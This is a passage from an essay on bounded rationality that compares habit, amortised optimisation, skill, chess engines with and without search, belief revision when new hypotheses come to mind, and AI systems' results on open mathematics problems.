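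The devaluation test can't distinguish these theories, since both predict that a habit will persist after the reward loses its value. Their predictions differ for actions that someone has repeated often even though they are no more rewarding than the alternatives. For example, a commuter could walk to the station by two equally pleasant routes, but has taken the left one 200 times because of roadworks on the right. Once the roadworks end, she should have no preference if she has stored accurate values for both routes, but she should keep going left if repetition is enough to create a habit.

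Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people performed a response separately from how valuable it was. Responses chosen more often during training became stronger habits, which had little relation to value-based measures of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* also reports modelling evidence that people learn habits through repetition alone. De Wit and colleagues report that people who rely more on model-free learning in a standard task do not behave more habitually in devaluation tests. These findings count against equating model-free learning with habit in people, but they are less of a problem for the broader claim that people sometimes plan and sometimes repeat stored responses.

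How limited agents compare with the ideal one depends on the theory of habit. A model-free agent still picks the action with the highest stored value, though that value may be out of date. An agent whose habits store no values isn't maximising anything when it acts from habit.

### One scale from habit to maximisation

Habit and maximisation can also be two ends of a single scale. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, describes an agent with a default probability for each act and a cost for departing from these defaults. The agent chooses its new probabilities to maximise

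expected utility − (1/β) × information used.

The information used measures how far the new probabilities are from the defaults. A higher β makes information cheaper. The best probability for an act a is

p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(βU(a)) / Z,

where p₀(a) is the default probability, U(a) is the utility of the act, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Economists had already derived this formula from theories of limited attention.

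Take an agent that by default chooses an act of utility 0 with probability 0.9 and an act of utility 1 with probability 0.1.

| β | Probability of the better act | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| increasing without limit | approaches 1 | approaches 3.3 |

At β = 0, the agent follows its defaults, which Bhandari calls pure habit. As β increases, it approaches the ideal agent. Between these extremes, it does best by departing only partly from its defaults. For example, at β = 2.2, each bit of information subtracts about 0.32 units of utility. Following the defaults is worth 0.1. Choosing the better act half the time is worth 0.5 − 0.23 = 0.27 after this deduction, whereas always choosing it would be worth 1 − 1.05 = −0.05.

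In this model, a creature of habit gradually becomes an ideal agent as its resources grow, so the two differ only in degree. But the model doesn't fit the overtrained rat very well. The formula uses the current utility of each act, so any agent with β above 0 responds at once when utilities change. Suppose β = 5 and the default probability of pressing the lever is 0.9. If pressing has a utility of 1 and resting 0, the agent presses more than 99% of the time. If the utilities are reversed, that immediately drops to about 6%.

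An overtrained rat can refuse to eat the pellets and still press the lever for them. It can judge that the pellets are bad, but this judgment doesn't affect its pressing. Bhandari's model could describe the rat with a β of 0 for pressing and a higher β for eating. But β would then describe which of the rat's actions use the computation, which depends on how the rat's brain is organised, and would no longer measure how much the rat can compute.

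More computing power would therefore not help a rat if the sight of a lever triggers a press before any planning starts. On Daw and colleagues' theory it would help, because more accurate planning would take control more often. There is some evidence that human habits give way when enough has changed. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts people to respond for it. Weak devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill, didn't affect these responses, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them.

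Something must still determine when planning takes over from habit. If this requires a further decision, the regress about how long to deliberate may return. Eder and Dignath think this regress defeats theories on which a separate controller corrects habits. They prefer a theory on which the amount of control depends on how much that control is expected to achieve.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

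AI researchers draw a similar distinction between two ways of finding good acts. A system that uses direct optimisation searches for the best act at the moment of choice, by evaluating candidates against an objective. A system that uses amortised optimisation has learned in advance to map situations to good responses, so it needs little or no search when it acts. This is called amortised because the computation done in training is spread over all the later occasions on which the system uses what it has learned.

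Using a trained network can save a lot of computing time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from a system trained on images of handwritten digits. Solving 1,024 optimisation problems from scratch took 8 seconds, whereas a trained network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos calls a system "fully amortized" if it doesn't use the objective after training.

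Such a system can fail a version of the devaluation test. For example, suppose a robot has learned to place its gripper exactly where it sees an object, but its owner now wants the gripper 1 centimetre to the right. A robot that searches for the position closest to the target will adjust as soon as it has the new target. A fully amortised robot will keep reaching for the object until someone retrains it, even if it has a faster processor.

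But many systems combine both methods. Amos describes "semi-amortized" systems, which typically start from a learned answer and improve it using the objective. Suppose the robot starts at its learned position, 1 centimetre from the new target, and each step halves the error. The error is 0.5 centimetres after one step and 0.125 centimetres after three. The robot acts purely from training if it takes no steps, and it can get as close to the target as required by taking more. In these systems, the difference between a stored response and an optimal one is a matter of degree, because the extra computation corrects the stored response.

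Language models can also use both methods. A developer who has a program for scoring answers can train a language model until its first answer usually scores well, or have it write 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the developer changes the scoring program, the second method reflects the change immediately, but the first requires more training. A trained model may also search at the moment of choice, by comparing possibilities as it writes out its reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether a network can do something like a search before it writes anything.

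A system can respond to a new goal without searching if the goal is one of the inputs it learned to respond to. If the robot had trained this way with many different targets, it could reach 1 centimetre to the right straight away. It would be insensitive only to changes that its input left out or that were too different from those in its training. So the objection that stored responses ignore changed goals applies to responses learned for one fixed goal, but not to all amortised optimisation.

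### Acting from habit for a reason

A driver takes the same turn to her office every weekday. One Saturday she sets out for the shops and takes the turn anyway. She had no reason to turn on Saturday, and if the sight of the junction also triggered the turn on Monday, she may seem to have had no reason then either. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* defends the view that situations activate habitual responses directly, without even implicit goals being involved. The opposing view is that habits still depend on the person's goals.

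A better reply is that on Monday she would have stopped herself if the turn hadn't suited her purposes, and on Saturday she would have done the same if she had been paying attention. This improves on replying that she learned the route to get to work, which is equally true of both turns. A passenger on the right train stays in her seat for a reason, although her reason doesn't move the train. Similarly, the driver can let a habit run for a reason even if the reason didn't trigger it. She must be able to notice when the habit no longer serves her and interrupt it. Most of de Wit and colleagues' participants could do this, since they largely stopped responding when the outcome had lost its value.

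Drummond and Niv reject the idea that our automatic responses are irrational and only deliberation is rational. Suppose the driver could spend 30 seconds checking a free traffic map before leaving. On one morning in a hundred, the map would show her a route that saves 20 minutes. Checking would save her an average of 12 seconds a day, less than the 30 it takes, so she does better to ignore the map. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply, because reading the map takes time.

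A good habit can still lead to an irrational act, just as a sensible rule for choosing hotels can lead to a bad booking. If a driver takes her usual turn just after hearing on the radio that there is a jam on that route, she acts irrationally, even though the habit is worth keeping.

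## Skill and deliberate reasoning

Skill is a learned ability to act well across varied situations. A driver may take her usual turn out of habit, but she uses skill when she brakes earlier in the rain or gives a wobbling cyclist more room, often without thinking it through. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasted habits, in which each performance copies the last, with skills, in which people keep adjusting what they do in the light of earlier attempts. A skilled driver may differ from the ideal agent only in speed and accuracy if her skill is very fast reasoning, but it has a different structure if she isn't reasoning at all.

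### Ryle's regress

Ryle opposed the view that an action is intelligent only if thought comes first, so that a good cook considers the rules of a recipe and then carries them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version of his argument:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
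3. To use knowledge of a fact, one must first consider the fact.
4. Considering a fact is itself an action.

To consider the recipe, the cook must use her knowledge of how to consider it, which requires her to consider a further fact, and so on. She would never start cooking. Since people do cook, Ryle rejected the second premise.

In 1975 the philosopher Carl Ginet rejected the third premise instead. Someone leaving a room uses her knowledge that the door will open if she turns the knob and pushes, without needing to consider it. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that the first premise holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. People often consider facts without intending to, as when a driver notices a red light and brakes, so considering a fact doesn't always require further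 knowledge.

These replies defeat the argument as stated, but a related problem remains. A cook who knows a hundred facts about sauces still has to pick out and use the right one when her sauce begins to separate. If she needs another fact to guide her to it, the regress returns. She might instead find it through some automatic mechanism, but Julia Tanney objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, that it is then unclear why we needed the facts to explain her success.

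One answer is that the facts still explain what the cook does to the sauce, even if they don't explain how she came to think of them. The regress does support the more modest conclusion of Hertzberg (2023), *Acting Automatically*, that people must be able to use at least some skills without instructions. Stanley and Williamson can accept this because they don't think people have to consult the facts they know.

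### Knowing how as knowing facts

Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way of riding that she knows, under a "practical mode of presentation", to be a way for her to ride.

Stanley and Williamson need the last condition for cases like this one. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells you, truly, that you could swim that way too. You believe her, but you might still drown if you fell into the pool. They can say that you know the right fact, but not in the practical way. Critics object that this condition is obscure, or that it brings in knowing how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem.

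The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the condition by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out. Similarly, someone thinks of swimming practically if she represents it as a combination of movements she can already make. On this view, a skill is something like a stored procedure, which a person could follow without working out why each step is best.

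The best-known evidence against Stanley and Williamson comes from Henry M., who lost the ability to form lasting memories of facts after brain surgery in 1953. In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Bzdak describes how Henry practised tracing the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Henry improved over three days, although he did not remember trying the task before. Bzdak concludes that Henry knew how to do the task without knowing that any particular way was a way of doing it.

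Their defenders point out that he couldn't begin until someone had explained the task to him again, so he may have needed factual knowledge each day in addition to whatever the practice had improved. This shows that facts played a part in his performance, but not that he improved by learning more of them.

Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, later proposed that a skill is a disposition to acquire the knowledge an action needs at the time it is needed. An advanced tennis player can tell from the server's movements where the ball will land. A good conversationalist can tell in the moment whether she should speak or stop. The proposal explains how skilled people cope with new situations, which no stock of general facts would cover. It leaves open whether the tennis player calculates where the ball will land or just sees it, so it doesn't imply that skill is a form of compressed calculation.

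### Whether experts think as they act

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it was a mistake to describe skill as knowledge of facts. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he argued that we can explain learning and skilful action without assuming that the mind or brain represents anything. On his account, beginners follow rules, but experts absorbed in an activity respond directly to the situation, as if to forces of attraction and repulsion. He therefore denied that skill is any kind of calculation, however fast. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), he argued that monitoring what we are doing as we do it reduces our performance "to at best competence".

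John McDowell replied that people can exercise reason in acting without a separate step of reasoning. A master playing blitz chess, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, still knows what he is doing and can explain why he made a move. McDowell holds that someone can act for a reason without having worked out what to do, so he doesn't regard skill as compressed calculation.

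Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* discusses Dreyfus and McDowell's dispute over the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who developed trouble throwing. Dreyfus blamed Knoblauch's thinking about his throws. McDowell answered that even when Knoblauch was playing well, he knew he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. This is true, but it doesn't explain why he released the ball at one moment rather than another. Experts can also be wrong about such details. Many cricket batsmen have believed that they keep their eye on the ball, but experiments have shown that they don't. McDowell's view is therefore more convincing about why experts act than about how they control the details.

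In the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart tried an informal experiment with the chess master Julio Kaplan. Kaplan had to add a stream of numbers while playing at about five seconds a move, and he held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players need little deliberation to choose good moves. But the experiment involved only one player, and addition may not interfere much with picturing moves on a board.

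The philosopher Barbara Montero rejects Dreyfus and McDowell's shared assumption that experts usually act without deliberating. She draws on her years as a ballet dancer, when she would think about how to respond to the music and whisper instructions such as "stretch-lift-whoosh" to herself. In *Chess and the conscious mind* (2019), she argues that players deliberate consciously even when they have only one minute each for the whole game. Her evidence includes two small studies and players' own reports, so it is far from conclusive. There is also evidence that highly experienced pilots analyse more than pilots with less experience, which helps them deal with problems quickly.

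### Thought guiding skill from above

Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain use the term "meshed" control for their account of how thought and more automatic processes work together in skilled performance. Thought sets the overall strategy, and the more automatic processes carry it out. For example, a mountain biker might decide to pass a rock on the left without deciding how to shift her weight. As the trail gets harder, she may need to think more, even though she is no less skilled. On this view, thinking interferes with a skill only when it takes over something that automatic processes do better.

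Ellen Fridland also thinks that strategy guides skilled action, and adds that skilled people learn what to pay attention to. But she resists treating their movements as mindless responses triggered by thought. A skilled biker continually adjusts her balance to the slope and surface, in ways too fine for her to describe. Fridland argues that Stanley and Williamson's theory doesn't account for this kind of motor control.

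On both accounts, real deliberation is part of skill but not all of it. When a biker reasons about which line to take past a rock, her reasoning could be an abbreviated version of what an ideal agent would do. Her balance is harder to describe that way, because she may never have made any calculations for her training to compress.

### What chess masters recognise

Chess is a better test of whether skill is compressed calculation, because most people learn it by calculating first. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. On the first attempt, the master correctly placed about 16 of roughly two dozen pieces, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only about three or four.

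The master's advantage therefore came mainly from knowing chess positions, not from a better general memory. Chase and Simon suggested that he saw the board as a few familiar groups of pieces, while the beginner saw individual pieces. Their experiment had only three participants, and later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions. This small advantage fits their explanation, since a random board will sometimes contain a familiar group by chance.

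Simon estimated that a chess master knows tens of thousands of patterns of pieces. When the master recognises one, it brings to mind moves that have worked in similar positions. In 1992 Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, a master intuits a move by recalling what earlier games and study have taught him, not by a fast, hidden search. He can then check a few promising moves by searching ahead.

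Dreyfus objected that experts respond to the position as a whole rather than to stored groups of pieces. In *Intuitions without concepts lose the game*, Montero (2011) argues against Dreyfus that even the intuitive part of chess is entirely rational. Simon's theory fits the recall results well, but recalling a position is not the same as finding a good move in it. Game-playing programs provide a more direct test, because programmers can remove the search and see how well the program plays on its remaining judgement.

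### Playing with and without search

Elo ratings are the usual measure of players' strengths. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Ratings are comparable only within the same pool of players, so the table separates the pools.

| System | Does it search? | Rating | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | yes | 5,185 | DeepMind's comparison of Go programs, 2017 |
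| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | 3,055 | the same |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | no | 2,895 | human players of blitz on the website Lichess, 2024 |
| Stockfish (chess) | yes | 3,652 | a rating list for chess programs, April 2026 |
| Leela Chess Zero | yes | 3,444 | the same |

The Go figures are the oldest, but they provide the cleanest comparison because the same network played with and without search. Without search, its Elo rating was 2,130 points lower. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would score less than one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The network alone was still rated only 89 points below the searching program that beat the European champion in 2015, so it should score about 37% against that program.

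A neural network can play strong chess without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 10 million games, using evaluations from Stockfish. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people, well above the 2,500 that puts a player ahead of 99.6% of those on Lichess, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Its rating against other programs was lower, perhaps because they exploited weaknesses that people did not.

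Training of this kind can reasonably be called compressed calculation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes it as distilling a search algorithm into a network. It also presents a network that recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and found the only drawing move. Fortresses are difficult for search programs because nothing decisive may happen within the moves they examine. Learned judgement can therefore sometimes do better than a limited search, as well as save time.

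More recent work has confirmed that a network can play chess very well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a network from the Leela project that plays at grandmaster level by choosing moves directly. BT4 also won the researchers' own match 5–0 against a player rated above 2100, but this is weaker evidence, since a grandmaster would probably win such a match too. The strongest chess programs still search. The April ratings in the table come from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). We can't measure the value of search by subtracting 2,895 from them, because the rating pools differ. Learned judgement can replace much of the search, but the Go result shows that search can still add a lot of strength.

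A network that plays "without search" may still look ahead. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied an earlier Leela network in positions with one clearly best line of play. From the network's internal activity, they could predict the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. Such a network seems to do something between pure recognition and a full search. But its fixed number of layers, 15 in BT4's case, limits how far ahead it can look.

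Reasoning in words alone has not produced comparable skill. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports no known case of a language model reaching competition level at chess this way.

### Storing past work

A trained network's skill comes from work done before the game. Sunehag calls stored information work-reducing if it lowers the minimum work needed for a task, all else being equal. In his simplest example, a program tests strings of n bits in order until it finds a secret one. Finding a 20-bit string could take up to 2²⁰ tests, or about a million. If the program already has the first 10 bits, it needs at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and each further bit halves that maximum.

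Someone could give the program those 10 bits during the task, or it could have kept them from an earlier task. The remaining search is the same in both cases, but only the stored bits count as part of the program's own competence. Sunehag therefore fixes how much outside information a system may receive, then compares its performance with different amounts of work. He calls this range of performance the system's grasp of the task. Grasp needn't rank systems in a single order, because a trained network may beat a searching program when each has a thousandth of a second and lose when each has an hour.

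A system's skill can depend on a large amount of earlier computation. A chess endgame table, for example, records whether each position with a few pieces is a win, a loss or a draw. These results follow from rules that fit on a page or two, but working them out takes an enormous amount of computation. Once the table exists, looking up a result takes very little. Two computers with identical processors can therefore differ greatly in skill if only one has the table. The computer without it could catch up during a game only by redoing much of the computation.

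We therefore can't judge what a system can do from its present computing power alone. We also need to know what work it has inherited and whether it can reuse that work. Sunehag gives an example from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents had used 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text, to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow. He argues that the proof improves human grasp only if it gives mathematicians ideas or methods that make related problems easier. Similarly, a chess player who finds a winning move after a long calculation will have to calculate just as long in the next difficult position unless she learns something from it that applies elsewhere.

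### The structure of skilled choice

A skilled player's moves can fit an expected-utility description whether or not she calculates expected utilities. Suppose two chess networks always choose the same move, the one most likely to win. If winning is worth 1 and any other result 0, both maximise expected utility. But one network, like DeepMind's transformer, estimates how good each legal move is and plays the one with the highest estimate. The other, like BT4, has learned which moves to play and need not estimate each move's value. The first network's structure resembles the ideal agent's much more closely.

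The difference would matter if their goal changed. Stanley and Williamson observe that only a very skilled player can lose on purpose without making it obvious. Such a player uses the same skill for a new goal. A programmer could make the first network play badly at once by having it choose the move with the lowest estimate, but its opponent would soon notice. The second network would adapt to new positions, as a skilled player does, but like an overtrained rat it would keep pursuing the old goal.

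## Options and hypotheses an agent cannot think of

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, so a player can list them all before choosing one. For most decisions, no such list of options is available. A gardener who finds holes in her plants' leaves has to think of what might be eating them and what she could do about it, and the right answers may not occur to her.

An agent has finite creativity if it chooses only among the options that occur to it and assigns probability only to the hypotheses it can formulate. Suppose the gardener considers two culprits, slugs (probability 0.6) and caterpillars (0.4), and two remedies. Slug pellets are worth 10 to her against slugs and nothing against caterpillars, while a caterpillar spray is worth 10 against caterpillars and nothing against slugs. She chooses the pellets, which have an expected utility of 6. Going out at night and picking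 the pests off by hand would be worth 7 in either case, but she doesn't think of it. An ideal agent with only her two options would also choose the pellets.

She has also never heard of vine weevils, beetles that cut notches in the edges of leaves. This is different from thinking they are unlikely. If she gave weevils a probability of 1% and then saw notches that were 50 times as likely with weevils as with slugs or caterpillars, she would raise that probability to about 34%. Because she doesn't know weevils exist, she can use the notches only to choose between slugs and caterpillars.

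The gardener's problem also differs from slow calculation. Someone who is unsure about a digit of pi knows all ten candidates and a method for deciding between them. The gardener has no such method, and although she might eventually remember weevils if she had once read about them, she can't tell when her list is complete.

A defender of the ideal could reply that she just hasn't searched for long enough, since any process a computer could simulate is somewhere on AIXI's list. This is a good reply only for an agent that can express every hypothesis and test each one. There are 10²⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters in an alphabet of 100 symbols, and an agent that reached the right one would still have to recognise it as a description of weevils.

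### Small worlds

Savage knew that his theory needs someone to draw up the list. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". The agent in his theory follows the first proverb to its limit by choosing a plan for every possibility in advance. He thought it ridiculous to try this, because nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

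He therefore meant people to apply the theory to small worlds, which leave out most distinctions between states. One of his examples is a man deciding whether to buy a sedan, a convertible or no car. He treats owning the convertible as an outcome with a fixed utility. In a more detailed model, owning it would be more like an act, since its value depends on repair bills, the weather and where he will be working next year. Savage admitted that he found it hard to say how people arrive at a small world or what justifies their choice. The axioms don't help, because the gardener's preferences can satisfy all of them in a small world that leaves out weevils.

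### When a new hypothesis comes to mind

Suppose the gardener has given a probability of 1 to the culprit being either slugs or caterpillars, and a neighbour then tells her about weevils. Ordinary Bayesian updating can never lower a probability of 1, so the probability of weevils would stay at 0 whatever she saw afterwards.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for an agent that becomes aware of a new hypothesis. The agent gives the new hypothesis some probability and lowers the probabilities of the old ones without changing the ratios between them.

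| Culprit | Before | After, if weevils get 0.25 | After, if weevils get 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slugs | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Caterpillars | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Vine weevils | not considered | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Slugs remain one and a half times as likely as caterpillars in both cases. The rule is called "reverse" because ordinary updating would undo it. If the gardener later ruled out weevils, her probabilities would return to 0.6 for slugs and 0.4 for caterpillars. The rule doesn't specify how much probability she should give weevils.

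Karni and Vierø derive their theory from preferences, as Savage did. They assume that an agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. They also distinguish new acts and new consequences from new links between familiar ones. The gardener, for example, may know about pellets and dead hedgehogs but never have considered that the pellets might cause the deaths. A later version of the theory, in *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø 2020), allows a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible.

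### When the ratios should change

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that the general version of the rule gives wrong results. In one of her examples, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower, and you give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that a second tenant might live there.

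The rule requires Bob and "a tenant" each to stay exactly as likely as the landlord. Since Bob is a tenant, this leaves a probability of 0 for the second tenant. A sensible guest might instead give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the second tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant would then be 0.6, so it would no longer equal the landlord's.

Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule, such as applying it only to named individuals, gives the right results in general. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds by dividing the change into two stages, in which the agent first revises her picture of the possibilities and then extends her probabilities to it. In the flat example, you would first notice that "a tenant" no longer picks out only Bob, so you would have no reason to keep its old ratio.

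Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give a different kind of counterexample. Someone going to the cinema thinks the film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the film's language might be simple or difficult. Knowing the cinema owner's tastes, she gives simple language a probability of 0.8. If she thinks 70% of films in simple language are thrillers, and 40% of the others, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. Conceiving of a new distinction has changed the ratio between the probabilities of two old hypotheses.

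A defender of the rule could say that she first drew a distinction, which should leave the ratio unchanged, and then used what she already knew about the owner, which is ordinary evidence. This seems right, but it makes the rule less useful. She must now judge whether a new idea bears on her old hypotheses before she can keep their ratio, and the rule doesn't help her do that. There may be no single rule for new ideas. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew applied the standard arguments for updating on new evidence to new ideas, and found that they don't all lead to the same conclusion, as they do for evidence.

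### "Something else"

The gardener could have prepared for surprises by including a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose she had given slugs 0.5, caterpillars 0.3 and "something else" 0.2. When she learns about weevils, she can move 0.15 of that 0.2 to them and leave 0.05 for anything still unknown. Her other probabilities stay the same, and she needs no special rule. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate new ideas well, and that the usual objection to catch-all hypotheses fails.

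In practice, she doesn't know how likely the notches are if the culprit is "something else". Suppose they have a probability of 0.1 if it is a slug or a caterpillar. If she gives them a probability of 0.01 under "something else", seeing them lowers the probability of this catch-all from 0.2 to about 0.02. If she gives them 0.9, it rises to about 0.69. The right number depends on what the unknown pests are like, and she needs the catch-all because she can't describe them. She has the same trouble with utilities, since she can't say how well pellets would work against an unknown animal.

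She might estimate the probability from her record. If two of her last ten garden mysteries had an answer she hadn't listed, 0.2 is a reasonable starting point. This works only if she has met many similar problems, and it doesn't give her a utility. Karni and Vierø (2014) use axioms about choice to derive both an agent's belief that it will discover unknown consequences and the utility it assigns to them. For example, a gardener who pays extra for pellets she can return may expect a surprise. But her choices would show only how much she expects to be surprised, and she could be badly wrong.

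### How options come to mind

Experiments usually give people a list of options, so they show little about how people come up with options. In 2003 the psychologists Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab tested 85 young handball players without giving them a list. Each player watched ten-second match scenes that ended in a frozen picture, and imagined having the ball. He first named the best action that came to mind, then had 45 seconds to name as many others as he could. Finally, he chose the best.

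Players changed their minds about 40% of the time. Experienced coaches tended to rate the first actions players thought of above later ones, and the first choice was on average better than the final one. Players who came up with fewer options also made better choices. This suggests that skilled players don't need a long list, because practice has taught them which actions to think of. It doesn't show that a long list makes a choice worse, since weaker players may produce more options because no good one stands out. The players were also in familiar situations, where we expect first thoughts to be at their best.

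Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman proposed in 2019 that people tend to think only of actions that are probable and generally valuable, without evaluating the rest. With Karen Huang, they later reported nine experiments on 3,972 people in the United States. People learned that some choices paid better than others, then had to come up with a choice that was good by a new standard. Choices that had paid well before came to mind more readily, even when past payments were irrelevant. People then used the new standard to compare the choices they had thought of.

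A person can plan carefully and still depend on stored values to determine which options she compares. If her circumstances change, planning will correct her ranking of those options, but it can't select one that never came to mind. She may never consider an action that is now useful because it used to be useless, and this mistake is less obvious than that of a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants.

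### Whether overlooking an option is irrational

Under expected utility theory, overlooking a good option is not irrational, because the theory applies only to the options a person already has. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, take a similar but slightly stricter view of intelligence. Considering only a few options because one can't evaluate them all does not necessarily show a lack of intelligence. Ignoring some options would show this in people who could recognise and evaluate every option without time or effort, but hardly anyone can.

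We can apply a more demanding standard by judging how well the agent looked for options. Suppose asking the neighbour would take the gardener time and effort worth 0.2 units of utility. If there is a 50% chance that he will suggest the torch, asking is worth 0.5 units on average, and she should ask. If the chance is 10%, asking is worth only 0.1, and she should buy the pellets. If she doesn't ask in the first case, we can fault her for that without also blaming her for failing to think of the torch, which she couldn't do at will.

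This standard distinguishes a doctor who forgets a common disease from a doctor in 1700 who never suspects a virus. The first could have used a checklist, but no reasonable amount of effort would have led the second to the idea. However, like Good's type II rationality, the standard requires an estimate of what a search will produce. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute knows that she is looking for a better move among the legal ones, while the gardener can't describe what she might find.

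### How a machine would choose its possibilities

Dominitz and Manski think an agent shows intelligence mainly in how it specifies its state space, the set of states it treats as possible. If the set is too small, the agent may reject an act that would be best in a state it left out. If the set is too large, the agent may keep considering acts that credible information would have ruled out.

They apply this to missing data. Suppose 80% of people answer a survey, and 60% of those say they have a job. If none of the people who didn't answer have jobs, the employment rate for everyone is 48%, and if all of them do, it is 68%. Surveying more people at the same response rate doesn't narrow this range. Only further information or an assumption about the people who didn't answer can do that. Assuming they have the same employment rate as those who did gives 60%. Assuming the two rates differ by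 at most 10 percentage points gives a range from 58% to 62%. In recent American election polls, response rates have often been below 2%, so the estimates depend almost entirely on what is assumed about the people who didn't answer.

The arithmetic is trivial, so a faster computer doesn't help in choosing the assumption. Dominitz and Manski see no indication that machine learning, the dominant kind of AI, will choose it better than people do. They also object to giving simple environments more weight, as AIXI does, because they know of no serious reason to think these are more likely to be real.

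Their argument is persuasive about the limits of computation, but it doesn't show that machines are worse than people at judging assumptions, since people disagree about them too. It also concerns possibilities that everyone can already describe, such as every employment rate from 0% to 100%. An agent that has neither the concept of a weevil nor an equivalent description, however, can't write down the state that includes weevils.

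An unforeseen possibility is especially harmful to an agent that has committed itself in advance. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises this problem for advanced AI systems that might commit early to a bargaining strategy. Such a system might not have conceived of the other side's attitude to fairness, and the earlier it commits, the less time it has to think of such possibilities.

### Open problems in mathematics

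Mathematics provides the best evidence about whether AI systems can find what nobody has found before, because open problems have no published solution to copy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest. A system had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

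OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test. Astra solved one of the problems in all six attempts at it, but 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

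These September figures are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them by proofs that OpenAI released that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372, claiming full solutions to 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

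In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent programs had checked it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the day after its release. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). The claim that AI systems can only reproduce proofs they have seen is therefore no longer plausible.

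### Finding proofs and forming concepts

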